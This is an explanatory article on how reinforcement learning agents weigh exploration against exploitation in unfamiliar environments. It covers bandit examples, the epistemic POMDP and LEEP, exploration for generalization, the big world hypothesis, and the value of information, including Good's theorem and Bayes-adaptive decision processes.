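# Exploration and the evaluation of untried actions by reinforcement learning agents in novel environments

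## Actions, rewards and what an agent cannot know without trying

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and over time it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Such programs have played Go, steered robots and picked the news stories that a website shows to a reader.

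A reinforcement learning agent receives reward only for the actions it takes, so it does not learn the value of an action it never tries. Trying an action takes time at the least, and sometimes has much more serious consequences. The problem is worst in environments the designers did not foresee, because past experience is then a poor guide to what an untried action will do.

### The basic terms

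A delivery robot has just been switched on in a building it has no map of. The robot's control program is the agent. The environment is everything the program acts on, including the corridors, the people in them and the robot's own battery. At each time step, the environment is in some state (where the robot is, how much charge it has, which doors are open) and the agent picks an action, such as going straight on or pushing a door. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. A delivery might earn 20 points, and every move without a delivery −1. A negative reward is a punishment, though the learning rule treats it like any other number.

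The usual mathematical model of this setting is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) sets out in its standard form. Its defining assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state. The agent does not know these probabilities at the start. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule for picking an action based on what it has observed. A policy may specify one action for each state, or it may give probabilities from which the action is drawn at random.

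The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counted for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a delivery on the second move gives a return of −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. A delivery on the fourth move gives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 20 = 11.87. The action value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. Suppose a door at the junction opens onto the two-move route and the corridor is the four-move route. Pushing the door then has an action value of 17 and taking the corridor has an action value of 11.87, so the robot should push the door. These are the true values for this building, but a robot new to it has only estimates of them, which at first are little better than guesses.

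The simplest rule for improving an estimate is this:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. If the old estimate is 4, the reward 10 and the step size 0.1, the new estimate is 4.6. A step size of 1/n on the nth try makes the estimate a plain average of all the rewards so far. A fixed step size gives recent rewards more weight, which is useful when conditions change, as in a building where people keep moving the furniture. When an action has consequences over many steps, the full algorithms replace the single reward with the return, or an estimate of it, and the rule otherwise has the same form. In its simplest form, with a separate estimate for each action, the rule updates only the estimate for the action taken, so when the robot takes the corridor,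 its estimate for the door doesn't change.

### Feedback that grades but does not correct

An agent's reward is evaluative, meaning it measures how good the chosen action was and gives no information about the other actions. If the agent receives eleven points for taking the corridor, that might be the best result available at that junction or the worst.

In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, the learner receives examples with the right answer attached, such as images of handwritten letters, each labelled with the letter it shows. A supervised version of the robot's task would include a list of junctions with the correct turn at each. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate how reinforcement learning differs with the example of a person looking for a phone signal where coverage is poor. The signal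 indicator shows how strong the signal is where the person is standing but not where it would be stronger, so the person has to walk around to find a better spot.

The robot also produces its own data by moving, whereas a supervised learner gets examples from a source it does not control. According to Amin and colleagues, this reliance on self-gathered data often limits how well an agent finally performs, because an agent that has visited only a small part of its environment bases its decisions on that part. The effect compounds in a task with many steps. If the robot leaves a door shut, it does not learn what is behind it or what choices it would have faced there.

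Reinforcement learning is easier in one respect, because the learner does not need accurate predictions everywhere. Barto and Dietterich point out that a model of the rewards can be badly wrong about almost every action and still work perfectly well, provided that it predicts the highest reward for the action that is actually best. The robot does not need a good estimate for each of forty bad routes, as long as it ranks them all below the good one.

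However, the agent does have to examine some of the bad actions. Barto and Dietterich point out that being the better of two actions is a relative property, so nobody can recognise it by inspecting one action alone. Finding the better of two routes therefore requires examining both, whereas a person looking up a name in a telephone directory can stop on finding it, because whether an entry is correct does not depend on the others. The argument is sound for an agent that knows nothing about the alternatives beforehand, but outside knowledge weakens it. If a delivery robot already knew that no delivery could take fewer than two moves, it could settle on the first two-move route it found.

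### Two levers

The two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is the smallest problem that shows what goes wrong. It has one state and two actions. Lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and lever B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the reward is 0. The agent is not given these probabilities. It pulls each lever once, then always pulls the one with the higher average reward so far.

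Suppose A gives a reward of 1 on its first pull and B gives 0. A's average is now 1 and B's is 0, so the agent pulls A. Later failures lower A's average, but after one success it can never reach 0. B's average stays at 0 because only a pull of B could change it, so the agent never pulls B again, even though B is the better lever. The same happens with a fixed step size strictly between 0 and 1 if both estimates start at 0, because each failure shrinks A's estimate by a constant fraction, which never brings it to 0.

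| First pull of A | First pull of B | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | fails | 0.10 | The agent pulls A for ever |
| fails | pays | 0.40 | The agent pulls B for ever |
| fails | fails | 0.10 | The first lever to pay shuts out the other |
| pays | pays | 0.40 | Later luck decides |

The bad start in the first row happens one time in ten, and the third row adds nearly four percentage points to that if the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin. In the second row the same rigid rule does no harm because it has fixed on the right lever by luck. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes this as a general pattern for 0-or-1 rewards, in which the rule keeps the arms whose first reward was 1 and permanently discards the others, so its results vary enormously from one run to the next.

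The standard measure of this loss is regret, the return lost compared with a stated reference policy, often the best one. Here the best policy is to pull B every time, and each pull of A gives up 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average. An agent stuck on A loses about 300 over a thousand pulls. Averaged over all possible starts, the first row alone contributes 30 per thousand pulls for as long as the agent plays, so regret grows linearly with the number of pulls. Under a sound method, regret grows more slowly than this, and the loss per pull approaches zero. A person analysing the agent can use regret to evaluate it, but the agent cannot compute its own regret because it does not know the best action's value.

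In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) trace this kind of failure to partial feedback, meaning that the agent sees only the reward of the action it takes. In their similar example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4. An agent that follows its averages gets stuck on the worse action with probability 1/4. If the machine displayed what both levers would have paid on every round, the same agent, just as hasty and still learning one step at a time, would see B's average rise to about 0.8 and would switch.

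Trying each lever more times at the outset makes the bad start rarer but does not rule it out. With three pulls of each, the chance that B fails every time while A succeeds at least once is 0.2³ × (1 − 0.5³), or 0.7 per cent, and the regret this causes still grows in proportion to time. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of warm-up pulls, there are problems on which an agent that afterwards only follows its averages has such linear regret. Adding randomness does not always solve the problem. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (2018) examines an agent that scores each lever on a random resample of that lever's own past rewards. If the best lever's record is a single 0, every resample of it is also 0, and the agent can stay stuck. A trial period that lengthens with the time available does work. *Introduction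 to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that an agent that knows it has T pulls in all, and sizes its trial period accordingly, can hold its regret to roughly T^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor and the number of levers.

Exploitation is taking the action that looks best on present estimates. Exploration is taking an action partly or wholly to learn from the result. An exploratory action need not be random. A robot may calculate carefully before choosing an unopened door, and it is still exploring if it cannot work out what is behind the door from what it already knows. One action can also both exploit and explore, since pulling the lever that looks best gives the agent more data about that lever.

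How much deliberate exploration an agent needs depends on the environment, and sometimes it needs very little. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) finds that when there are very many arms, an agent that always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far performs well in simulations. It also proves that this agent's regret grows more slowly than time, though not at the best possible rate. The paper attributes this to a kind of free exploration. Roughly, when good arms are plentiful, the agent can abandon several of them after bad luck and still find one that is nearly the best, because it switches to another arm when one disappoints. An agent with only two levers, or in a building with only one short route, lacks these spare options.

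### Chance and ignorance

B's unlucky first pull involves two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance in the environment, often called aleatoric uncertainty. Even someone who knew that B gives a reward with probability 0.8 could not say for certain whether the next pull will give one. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which here is the agent's ignorance of the 0.8 figure. The agent can reduce only this second kind, by pulling the lever.

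A single payout from B has a standard deviation of 0.4 no matter how many times anyone pulls, but the typical error in the estimate of B's average payout shrinks with more pulls. It is 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of pulls, which gives 0.1 after sixteen pulls and 0.02 after four hundred. Foster and Rakhlin's confidence intervals, ranges that contain the true value with high probability, shrink in the same way with the number of times the agent has tried that particular action. Patrolling the corridor, however long, therefore does not reduce the robot's uncertainty about a door. If the building changes, old data become outdated and some of the uncertainty returns.

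Whether an outcome is a matter of chance to an agent depends on what the agent can observe. If a lift breaks down one day in five, the breakdowns are a matter of chance to a robot unless it can read the maintenance schedule, which would make them largely predictable.

An agent that stores only a lever's average reward cannot tell whether an average of 0 came from one pull or a thousand. It can keep track of this difference with a belief, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the environments it might be in. The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each environment by the probability that environment gave to the latest observation, then rescaling so that the total is 1. Suppose the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that B pays with probability 0.8 or with probability 0.2. After one failure, the probability that B pays at the higher rate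 falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The expected payout from B is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the agent still gives a one-in-five chance that B is the better lever.

An agent that holds a belief about B can still remain in the trap. If it knows that A pays half the time and always takes the action with the higher expected payout, it compares 0.5 with 0.32 and pulls A. That pull provides no information about B, so the belief about B stays at 0.2 and the agent makes the same choice next time. To go back to B, the agent must give weight to what it would learn from the pull as well as to the expected payout.

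### Exploring within a run and across runs

Much reinforcement learning takes place in episodes. Each episode is one run of a task from start to end, after which the environment resets. In a 2019 forum exchange, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished two different activities that "exploration" can refer to in this setting.

Across-episode exploration means varying behaviour between training runs to find out what earns reward. Suppose engineers train the delivery robot in a thousand simulated buildings. On some runs the training algorithm makes it take odd turnings, and the turnings that lead to quick deliveries become more frequent in later runs. People designed the procedure that produces this variety, and the policy being trained does not assess whether a given detour is worthwhile. Within-episode exploration means finding out, during a single run, which environment one is in.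 The trained robot starts in an unfamiliar building, rolls to the end of the hall to look at the floor sign, and chooses its route based on what it sees. Here the policy itself explores, because training runs that began with a look at the sign tended to end in more reward. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Its training randomly varied features of the game, so the system would check how much health a monster called Roshan had in the current game.

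A simulated robot that falls down the stairs during training wastes some computing time, but a real robot that tries the stairs to learn about the building has only that one run and cannot be reset.

Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning, who train agents to learn new tasks quickly, make a similar distinction using different terms. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "exploration" for what the agent does to work out its current task, and "meta-exploration" for the search that the surrounding training process carries out. These terms don't match Shah's exactly, because in the tutorial's setting an agent may get several episodes in the same new task before anyone scores it, so its exploration can run over several resets.

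Even the two levers fit either description, depending on whether one counts each pull as an episode or the whole sequence as one long run. The distinction is even less clear for an agent that keeps learning while in use. When such a robot turns down an unknown corridor, the trip may show it which building it is in, and the reward at the end may also change the policy it follows later.

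## Why training beforehand does not settle how to act in an unforeseen environment

Training covers only a finite number of environments, and more than one account of the world will fit what the agent saw in them. Engineers still have good reason to have a robot explore in simulation and then deploy it with a finished policy, because exploring a real building takes time and can do damage. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) notes that agents today typically stop learning before deployment.

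Suppose that in all thousand simulated buildings, the doors that opened when pushed were green and stood next to a stairwell. This record fits equally well with the rule that green doors open and the rule that doors next to stairwells open. If a new building has a green door at the far end of a corridor, away from any stairwell, only the first rule predicts that it will open. More practice in the same buildings would not show which rule is correct. Similarly, an agent can earn the same rewards throughout training by pursuing either of two goals, so it may learn the wrong one.

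### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, express this situation as a decision problem that they call the epistemic POMDP. POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, one in which the agent sees only part of the state. The construction has four steps:

1. Start with a belief over environments. Each one is a complete Markov decision process with its own transition probabilities and rewards.
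2. Update the belief by Bayes' rule on everything the agent saw in training. Environments that conflict with the training data drop out, but many usually remain.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment at random from the updated belief and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
4. Let the agent see its state within that environment (where the robot is, say) but not the result of the draw.

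The real environment may be fully observable in the ordinary sense. What the agent lacks is knowledge of how that environment works, and the construction treats this ignorance as a hidden part of the state. The return of a policy π is then its average return over the candidate environments, weighted by the belief:

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π)

Here M is a candidate environment, D is the training data and J_M(π) is the expected return of the policy in M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that J(π) equals the expected return at test time, provided that the real environment was drawn from the distribution the belief started with. Under that condition, the updated belief gives the probability that each candidate is the real environment, so averaging J_M(π) over the belief gives the expected return at test time. The best policy in the constructed problem is therefore also the best one to deploy, on average.

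At the delivery robot's junction, going through the door had a value of 17 and taking the corridor had a value of 11.87. Suppose that after training the robot assigns probability 0.7 to the door being unlocked and 0.3 to it being locked. Under a policy of always pushing the door, the robot gets 17 if the door is unlocked. If the door is locked, the robot pushes forever at −1 a move, for a return of −10. The average return is 8.9, which is worse than taking the corridor. A policy of pushing once, then taking the corridor if the door does not move, gets 17 or 9.68, for an average of 14.8.

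This last policy needs a memory, since the robot is in the same place before and after a failed push. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy in an epistemic POMDP generally depends on earlier events in the episode, because those events give the agent information about which environment it is in.

### Repeating a wrong guess

Ordinary training does not produce this kind of policy, as Ghosh and colleagues showed with a task very close to plain image classification. They used FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures with ten possible labels. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its label. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent must guess again on the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total.

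One experiment compared three agents that had to label pictures, guessing again whenever they were wrong. The first was trained on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate action values. The second made the same first guess as the DQN agent but, if that was wrong, picked at random from the ten labels from then on. The third used a classifier trained on the same pictures, starting with the likeliest label and moving to the next likeliest after each wrong guess. All three did equally well on the training pictures. On new pictures the DQN agent did worst, because when its first guess was wrong it kept repeating that guess.

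To illustrate the size of the penalty, suppose the evidence from training supports a belief that a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.6, a pullover with probability 0.3 and a coat with probability 0.1.

| Rule for guessing | Expected wrong guesses (limit of 20) |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 8.0 |
| "Shirt" first, then at random among all ten labels | 3.5 |
| At random each time, with the best fixed probabilities | 1.7 |
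| "Shirt", then "pullover", then "coat" | 0.5 |

The third row is for an agent with no memory. Ghosh and colleagues show that such an agent does best when it guesses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that label. Here those probabilities are about 47, 33 and 19 per cent, so the probability of guessing each of the less likely labels is higher than the agent's belief in it.

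Poor exploration during training does not explain the DQN agent's failure, because the experimenters filled its store of experience with every possible guess for every training picture before training began. The agent therefore had complete information about the 10,000 pictures, and the best policy for those pictures is to give a fixed answer to each. An agent that gets every training picture right on its first guess gains nothing in training from knowing what to do after a mistake. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, points out that when the fixed policy mislabels a new picture, it never finds the right label, whereas even completely random guessing eventually would.

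Many training algorithms encourage some randomness, but the same amount of randomness everywhere can be nearly as bad as none. A proof by Ghosh and colleagues uses a branching maze that can be pictured as a building with ten junctions in a row. The goal is at the far left or far right, with equal probability, and a robot returns to the start after each failed trip. Without a memory, the robot does best to toss a coin at the first junction and then keep going the same way, which succeeds half the time. If it also takes a wrong turn one time in ten at each of the nine later junctions, its success rate falls to 19 per cent. If it tosses a coin at every junction, it succeeds once in 1,024 trips on average. Randomness helps only at the first junction, where the robot does not know which way is right.

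### Training several policies on different samples

Nobody can compute the belief over all environments exactly for realistic problems, so Ghosh and colleagues proposed an approximation called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). LEEP randomly resamples the training levels several times, so that each sample repeats some levels and omits others, and trains one policy on each sample. The samples represent the different environments the agent might be in.

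LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives each action, then rescaling these probabilities so that they sum to 1. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.8, the combined policy goes left 53 per cent of the time and right 47 per cent. The combined policy can therefore still take any action that at least one policy favours. Training also penalises each policy for differing from the combined policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

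Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of video games whose levels are generated by a program, so it is easy to produce levels an agent has never seen. They chose four games in which earlier work had found a large gap between training and test scores, and trained on 200 levels of each, with four policies in the ensemble and five repetitions. LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a widely used training algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish the two scored about the same, though LEEP's results varied less between repetitions. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy, while LEEP showed no such decline.

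Some of the gain came from having four policies, since an ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, but by less than LEEP did. Averaging the policies' probabilities instead of taking the highest gave worse results. Four resamples are a crude substitute for a belief over all environments, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge.

LEEP's policies also have no memory, so they can spread probability over several actions but cannot test an action and use the result. Another example in the paper shows why this matters. Two environments are equally likely. Lever 1 gives a reward of 1 in the first and −2 in the second, lever 2 does the reverse, and doing nothing gives 0. Without memory, the best policy is to do nothing, even though one of the levers would be better in either environment. An agent that remembers its rewards can pull lever 1 once, for an expected reward of −0.5, and then choose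 the lever that gives 1 on every later move.

### Exploring more widely during training

The clothing test gave the agent every possible experience of its training pictures. In larger environments, an agent has to gather its own experience and usually leaves gaps. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) examined whether filling those gaps during training helps the agent in environments it meets later.

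In the simplest test by Jiang and colleagues, an agent moves on a five-by-five grid. In training, it always starts in one corner and the goal is in the next corner, four moves away along the edge. At test time, it starts in a different corner, eight moves from the goal. They compared two agents with the same learning rule. One took a random action with a small fixed probability and otherwise took the action that looked best. The other added a bonus to actions it had seldom tried. Over 100 trials of 1,000 episodes each, both quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, the first agent did much worse and its results varied widely, while the second reliably found the best route. At test time, the agent needed to know about squares away from the edge, which were useless for the training task.

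For larger problems, Jiang and colleagues built a method called EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble). Several output units of one neural network each predict the range of returns an action might bring. EDE steers the agent towards actions for which these predictions differ, because the difference indicates that the agent lacks experience of them. If the predictions agree on a wide range, the outcome varies by chance, partly because the agent does not know which level it is in.

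On new Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, previously the strongest method of the same type. Jiang and colleagues also tested it in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. Changing only how an existing agent, Rainbow, explored raised its score from 4.3 to 11.7 per cent. Because the agent keeps training on new worlds, the Crafter result shows faster learning across many worlds and is weaker evidence about performance in unseen ones.

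More exploration did not always help. Two methods that sought out all uncertainty, including the part due to chance, did worse on Procgen than plain DQN. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most of the exploration methods it covers aimed at higher scores in games where rewards are hard to find, so the evidence on this question is narrower than the amount of research on exploration might suggest.

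Jiang and colleagues assume that a single policy is best in every level, and that their agent needs only to find it. Their test levels, like those of Ghosh and colleagues, come from the same generator as the training levels. A building that the agent's designers did not foresee may differ from the training buildings in ways that no generator included. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, still names poor generalization to environments unlike the training ones as the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in the real world.

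### A world larger than the agent

Javed and Sutton (2024) argued that more training can never close this gap completely, because the world is always larger than the agent. Under this "big world hypothesis", the agent is limited by its capacity as well as its data. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a small agent that cannot store all the information in the world, so it must choose well what to take in, keep and discard. A robot with room for fifty floor plans, working in a city with thousands of buildings, might do best to learn each building's plan on arrival and delete an old one. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes continual learning under this hypothesis as tracking the world rather than memorizing it.

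The argument is also a problem for the epistemic POMDP, which relies on a belief that includes the real environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent inside its environment must be smaller than it, and may be unable to store even one correct hypothesis about how the environment works. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) takes up a related distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage, who held that Bayesian decision theory applies to "small worlds", and not to problems in which it is hard to list the possible states or form beliefs about them. If the robot's belief covers only locked and unlocked doors, and this door opens with a badge, the equality between J(π) and the test-time return no longer holds.

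Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give the argument a mathematical form. They model the agent as a program running inside a larger computation and prove that capacity limits every such agent, however large. They also conclude that any such agent does worse if it stops learning. This result depends on their chosen objective, interactivity, which in their experiments measures how much continued learning reduces an agent's prediction errors compared with an agent that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops is bound to score badly. A thermostat works well with one fixed rule even in a very big world, so the world's size matters only if the task depends on more of the world than the agent can store.

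### When broad training is enough

The opposite view is that broad enough training could make experiments on arrival unnecessary. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that deep neural networks will keep converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that model became accurate enough, engineers could train an agent inside it, and the agent would need no practice in the real environment. But Jeen expects simulators learned from data to be only approximately right, and sometimes badly wrong about situations outside the data.

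Broad training is enough if one policy is best in every environment the agent might be in, because the agent then doesn't need to know which one it is in. A policy that is best in nearly all of them may not be good enough. For example, an action that earns 1 per move in 99 per cent of the candidate environments and −200 in the rest averages −1.01 per move, which is worse than doing nothing.

Training can also succeed if the agent's observations identify the environment and it has learned to read them well. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that feeds otters in zoos. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which finds the otters 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a map. It learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so it relies on maps. In new zoos, relying on maps is worse than looking through the windows if the robot misreads more than 5 per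 cent of them. Training in enough zoos could bring its error rate below 5 per cent, which would make following the map the right choice. Rahme describes the limiting case for the guessing task, in which the training set contains every possible picture and the fixed policy does just as well in use as in training.

How well training can prepare an agent for an unforeseen environment depends on how well the agent can learn how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that this ability limits how well any agent can generalize. An agent that cannot learn an accurate model is not guaranteed to perform well on long tasks.

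Even a perfect model of how buildings work leaves out some facts about a particular building. A robot trained in a million buildings could learn that 70 per cent of such doors are unlocked without learning whether this one is. Training could also settle the policy before the robot arrived, by teaching it to push the door once and take the corridor if the door is locked, but the robot would still have to push the door to find out whether it is.

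## The value of information and the value of outcomes

By pushing an unfamiliar door, the delivery robot learns whether it is unlocked and may also deliver the parcel sooner. The value of what an agent learns from an action is separate from the value of the outcome, which depends on the agent's goal. An action can rate high or low on either, as four of the robot's options in a new building show.

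| Action | What it earns | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Take a corridor the robot has already mapped | A lot | Almost nothing |
| Take a fast lift with a floor plan on its wall | A lot | A lot |
| Drive round the car park reading number plates | Nothing | A lot, none of it useful for deliveries |
| Wait beside a blank wall | Nothing | Nothing |

To choose well, an agent has to put the information it expects from an action and the reward it expects on a common scale. An agent that ignored information would never try a door that looked slightly worse than the corridor, and it might keep exploring the car park indefinitely if it ignored reward.

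### Trying an unknown lever

Suppose a machine has two levers, and the agent knows that one of them gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. The other gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent assigns these possibilities probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The agent would learn which is true by pulling the second lever once.

On the first round, the unknown lever is the worse choice, with an expected reward of 0.3 against 0.5. But if it pays 1, the agent can pull it on every remaining round, and if it pays 0, the agent can go back to the known lever. Over n rounds, the expected total from trying the unknown lever first is

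0.3 × n + 0.7 × 0.5 × (n − 1) = 0.65n − 0.35

and the total from always pulling the known lever is 0.5n.

| Rounds | Known lever throughout | Unknown lever first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.15 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 64.65 |

Trying the unknown lever is worthwhile if the game lasts at least three rounds, although the trial will probably fail. The agent ends up half a point worse off in seven runs out of ten, but in the other three it gains half a point on every round, which is enough to outweigh the losses. If the game has no fixed end and later rewards count for less, the discount factor γ takes the place of the number of rounds, and the trial is worthwhile when γ is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

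A pull in the last round reveals as much as a pull in the first, but the information has no value because the agent has no later choice in which to use it.

### What an observation is worth

The value of information is the rise in expected return that comes from being able to decide after an observation instead of before it. Where e is a possible observation and a is an action or plan,

value of information = Σ P(e) × max E[return | a, e] − max E[return | a]

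with each maximum taken over a. If somebody told the agent for free what the unknown lever paid, its expected total would be 0.65n, so this information is worth 0.15n. Over ten rounds, the agent should pay an informant up to 1.5 if it has no other way to find out. Since it can find out by pulling the lever, at an average cost of 0.35, it should not pay an informant more than that.

The engineer Ronald Howard developed this measure in a 1966 article, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He argued against using Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure how much information matters to a decision. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so if losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount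 of information.

In the lever example, learning the unknown lever's reward yields 0.88 bits of information on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If the lever's better reward were 0.4 instead of 1, with the same probabilities, a pull would still yield 0.88 bits, but the information would have no value because the agent should use the known lever whatever it finds. An observation has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does.

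Howard analyzed a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, the company does best to bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost exactly would add 1/96. Knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the profit, even though the rival bid's range is only twice as wide. A company that knows the rival bid can choose whether to win by bidding just below it, which knowing its own cost doesn't allow. Knowing both would add 29/96, more than the sum of the two separate gains. An agent that values resolving each uncertainty separately can therefore undervalue a plan that resolves several.

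These figures assume perfect information. Howard treated them as an upper limit on the value of any real experiment, because an experiment usually leaves some uncertainty.

### When free information helps

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and for a reinforcement learning agent it is the return. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found the same idea in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identified a 1931 article by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

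The proof compares an agent that looks before choosing with one that does not. The agent that looks can pick the best action for each possible observation, while the other has to pick one action to cover them all. Since the agent that looks could also pick that same action every time, it can't do worse on average. It does better if the observation might change its choice. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent that looks to a government that can choose the best tax scheme for each state instead of imposing one on the whole country.

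At the robot's junction, the best plan was to push the door once and take the corridor if it was locked, for an average return of 14.80. If a glass panel lets the robot see whether the door is locked without using a move, the average rises to 0.7 × 17 + 0.3 × 11.87 = 15.46. This information is worth only 0.66 because the robot could already find out by pushing, wasting one move only if the door was locked.

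Good's theorem assumes that information is free, and for a reinforcement learning agent this is the condition that fails most often. An agent usually learns by acting, which takes time and may forfeit reward. The theorem therefore supports looking through the panel but does not settle whether to push the door.

Looking must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also expect to update its belief by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action given the new belief. The DQN agent in the clothing test violated this condition by repeating its wrong guesses.

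Good's theorem can also fail in a less obvious way, when the possible observations overlap. His proof assumes that exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive answers comes back. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a single hand and 60 possible positions. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position either side. The person can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, so neither is worth buying before looking. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the bet on "even" now looks worth buying, but it loses. The same happens at every position, so someone who knows this in advance does better not to look.

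This case depends on the viewer being unable to work out which evidence the glance provided. A program could have this problem if it kept only the list of possible positions, with no record of how it got that list, but it normally would not if it stored its sensor reading and how likely each reading is at each position.

Two more exceptions come from changing the theory of choice. Ahmed and Salow show that an agent averse to risk in certain ways that expected utility theory forbids may reasonably refuse free evidence. Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about facts that the choice cannot influence. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". The proof is valid, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge, so the disagreement is about its assumptions. An agent that maximizes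 expected return by Bayes' rule satisfies most of them by design, but not the assumption that evidence is free, because it has to give up reward to get information.

### Making the belief part of the state

The lever calculation weighed the cost of a trial against its later benefits. The Bayes-adaptive decision process extends this calculation to any environment. The epistemic POMDP treated the identity of the environment as a hidden part of the state. Here the agent works with a larger state, made up of the ordinary state s and its current belief b. An action changes both. The agent cannot predict what it will observe, but it can calculate how probable each observation is under its present belief, and what its belief would be afterwards. The enlarged problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process with known probabilities, and its best policy satisfies

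V(s, b) = max E[r + γV(s′, b′)]

where V is the highest expected return available, r is the next reward, s′ and b′ are the next state and belief, and the maximum is over actions.

With the levers, the ordinary state never changes, so only the belief matters. Let b be the probability that the unknown lever pays 1, and suppose it is 0.3. With one round left, the agent's best expected return is 0.5, from the known lever. With two rounds left, starting with the known lever gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and starting with the unknown lever gives 0.95. With three rounds left, starting with the known lever gives 0.5 plus the 1 available from the last two rounds, or 1.5, and starting with the unknown lever gives 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. The agent therefore explores with three rounds left but not with two. The calculation includes no reward for learning, and exploration maximizes return only because a better-informed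 belief leads to better choices later.

This is the best possible behaviour on average if the starting belief is right, but it does not guarantee that the agent finds the best action. With γ at 0.5, trying the unknown lever has an expected return of 0.95, while staying with the known lever has an expected return of 1. The agent therefore never tries the unknown lever, even though that lever has a three in ten chance of paying twice as much as the known one.

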